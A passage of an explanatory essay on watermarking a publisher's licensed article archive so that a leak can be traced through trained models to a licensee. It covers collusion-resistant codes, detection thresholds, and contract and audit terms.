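A studio can read every position directly from a leaked film. The publisher would have to detect each position through the model, so it needs many more marks. Suppose it marks each position with one of two random strings. Wei and colleagues needed about 90 appearances to detect a hash in BLOOM. At that rate, 6,300 positions need 567,000 insertions, or about 57 in each of the publisher's 10,000 articles. If each string takes 80 tokens, the strings add about 45 million tokens to an archive of ten million.

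The 610-position code would still need about 55,000 insertions, or five or six per article, which would make the archive 44% longer. A single string identifying one licensee would need only 90.

The publisher can tolerate some misreadings. With detection at two standard deviations, the publisher would choose the wrong string in about 8% of positions, if the losses are independent and normally distributed. These errors would lower the three colluders' average score from about 670 to 560, which is still above Tardos's threshold of 420. The shorter codes leave less room for such errors.

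Marking the wording avoids the extra text but provides too few positions. The publisher could give each batch of articles one of two green-list keys, so that each batch carries one position of the code. Even with batches of 94 documents, the smallest that Kirchenbauer and colleagues tried, 10,000 articles provide only 106 positions, far fewer than any code in the table needs.

Longer marks are harder to extract accurately even when the detector can examine the data itself, according to *AMUSE* (2024), which proposes a way to watermark image datasets.

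Little published work, even from 2025 and 2026, seems to address tracing a leaked training set through a model to one of several licensees. The closest research traces leaked copies of models. *BlackCATT* (2026) studies federated learning, in which several organisations train a model together and each holds a copy. Ordinary marks identified a single leaker but failed when organisations combined their copies, for example by averaging the parameters. *ZK-Trace* (2026) correctly identified a single leaker in all 400 trials with 40 copies. Its mark designed to resist three colluders lowered each copy's accuracy by 4.8 to 6.1 percentage points.

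In both cases, whoever distributes the model can put the fingerprint directly into its parameters, whereas the publisher can only mark the data and rely on a developer's training to carry the fingerprint into a model.

### When one key per licensee is enough

With five licensees, the publisher can mark each licensee's copy with an independently drawn key and does not need a code. Each of these keys then marks the whole archive. For the articles on its website, the publisher can use a sixth key or no mark.

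The publisher has to compare each licensee's key with random alternatives, as in an ordinary rank test. It cannot accuse a licensee just because their key scores highest, since some key will score highest even if nobody leaked anything. If it tests five keys at a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000 each, the chance of at least one false match is at most 1 in 20,000.

Independent marks can withstand some mixing. Trappe, Wu and Liu studied colluders who average their copies of a picture or recording, and gave an algorithm that finds the colluders' independent marks without checking every recipient separately. With NEC's 1,000-number mark, averaging k copies gives each colluder a score of about √(1000/k). Three colluders would each score about 18, and it would take about 28 colluders to bring the score down to 6.

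If two licensees mixed their copies by picking each article at random from one or the other, each key would still cover about 5,000 articles. That may be enough to detect the marks if a developer trains on the articles many times, but a mark that was barely detectable in the full copy could become undetectable.

Comparing copies is a greater threat to short marks than to paraphrases. A random reference number looks ordinary to someone with one copy, but two licensees who compare theirs will see that it is the only difference and can delete it. Tardos's code keeps some positions the same across copies to prevent this, whereas independent random strings almost never agree. Paraphrased copies differ in nearly every sentence, so comparing them does not reveal a small set of marks to remove. Colluders can still rewrite everything, but a single licensee could do that without a second copy.

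One key per licensee is therefore enough when there are few licensees, a leak would probably come from only one or two of them, and the developer trains on text that still carries the marks. Most of the work is in preparing the copies. At the correction rate in STAMP's test, editors would have to correct 15,000 articles across five paraphrased versions of the archive. Adding random strings takes much less work, but it only suits licensees who are unlikely to compare copies.

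### What a match means under the licence

*Adversarial Attacks for Good* (2026), a survey of ways to protect images, calls licensed release "the cleanest tracing setting" because the owner can prepare the data in advance. The owner can also set the terms of the contract, which matter because a match only identifies a copy, and whether there was a breach depends on what someone did with it.

The table lists three restrictions that a licence may impose while still permitting some training. For each one, it shows what a match does not establish and which contract terms could help.

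| The licence forbids | A match leaves open | Useful contract terms |
|---|---|---|
| Passing the articles on | Whether the licensee sold them, a hacker stole them or someone planted them | Access logs and a duty to report security breaches |
| Using them for later models | Whether the licensee trained on them again or built on a permitted model | A record of each model's data and starting parameters |
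| Training after expiry | When the training took place | Dated training records and proof of deletion |

If the contract restricts later models, it has to specify whether the licensee may fine-tune a permitted model trained on the articles to make a new one. The new model could show the mark even though the licensee never used the articles again. The contract also has to specify whether the licensee may train another model on the permitted model's answers.

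It is difficult to prove that a licensee trained on the articles after its licence expired, because a mark doesn't show when training took place. The publisher can change the key with each yearly delivery, but the key only identifies which delivery was used. Testing every release helps a little. If the mark appears in a new model but not in the previous one, the licensee may have trained on the articles between the two releases, or the earlier test may have missed the mark. A clause requiring the licensee to delete the articles at expiry would rule out the defence that the mapping company tried in Singapore, but the publisher would still need a way to check compliance.

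Wang and colleagues describe a market in which contributors authorise the use of their data for one model at a time, and a broker is supposed to tell them about each sale and pay them for it. A contributor who finds the mark in a model still has to check the payment records to see whether the broker reported that sale.

*AMUSE* criticises data marketplaces for relying only on user agreements, which buyers can easily ignore. Audit rights would make such agreements easier to enforce, and the necessary records need not be large. A list of every document in a ten-trillion-token corpus would take about one terabyte, assuming 1,000 tokens per document and 100 bytes per entry. Each entry could hold the document's hash, source and date of use. Auditors would have to compare a sample with the stored data, because a dishonest licensee could leave entries out.

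The contract could also let a match trigger an audit without treating it as proof of breach, so the publisher could accept weaker evidence. If it tested 50 models for five keys at a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000, it would expect at most one needless audit for every four rounds of testing. The publisher could examine the records of the licensee whose key matched, which might show how the articles got out. It would still need a court order to see the second developer's records.
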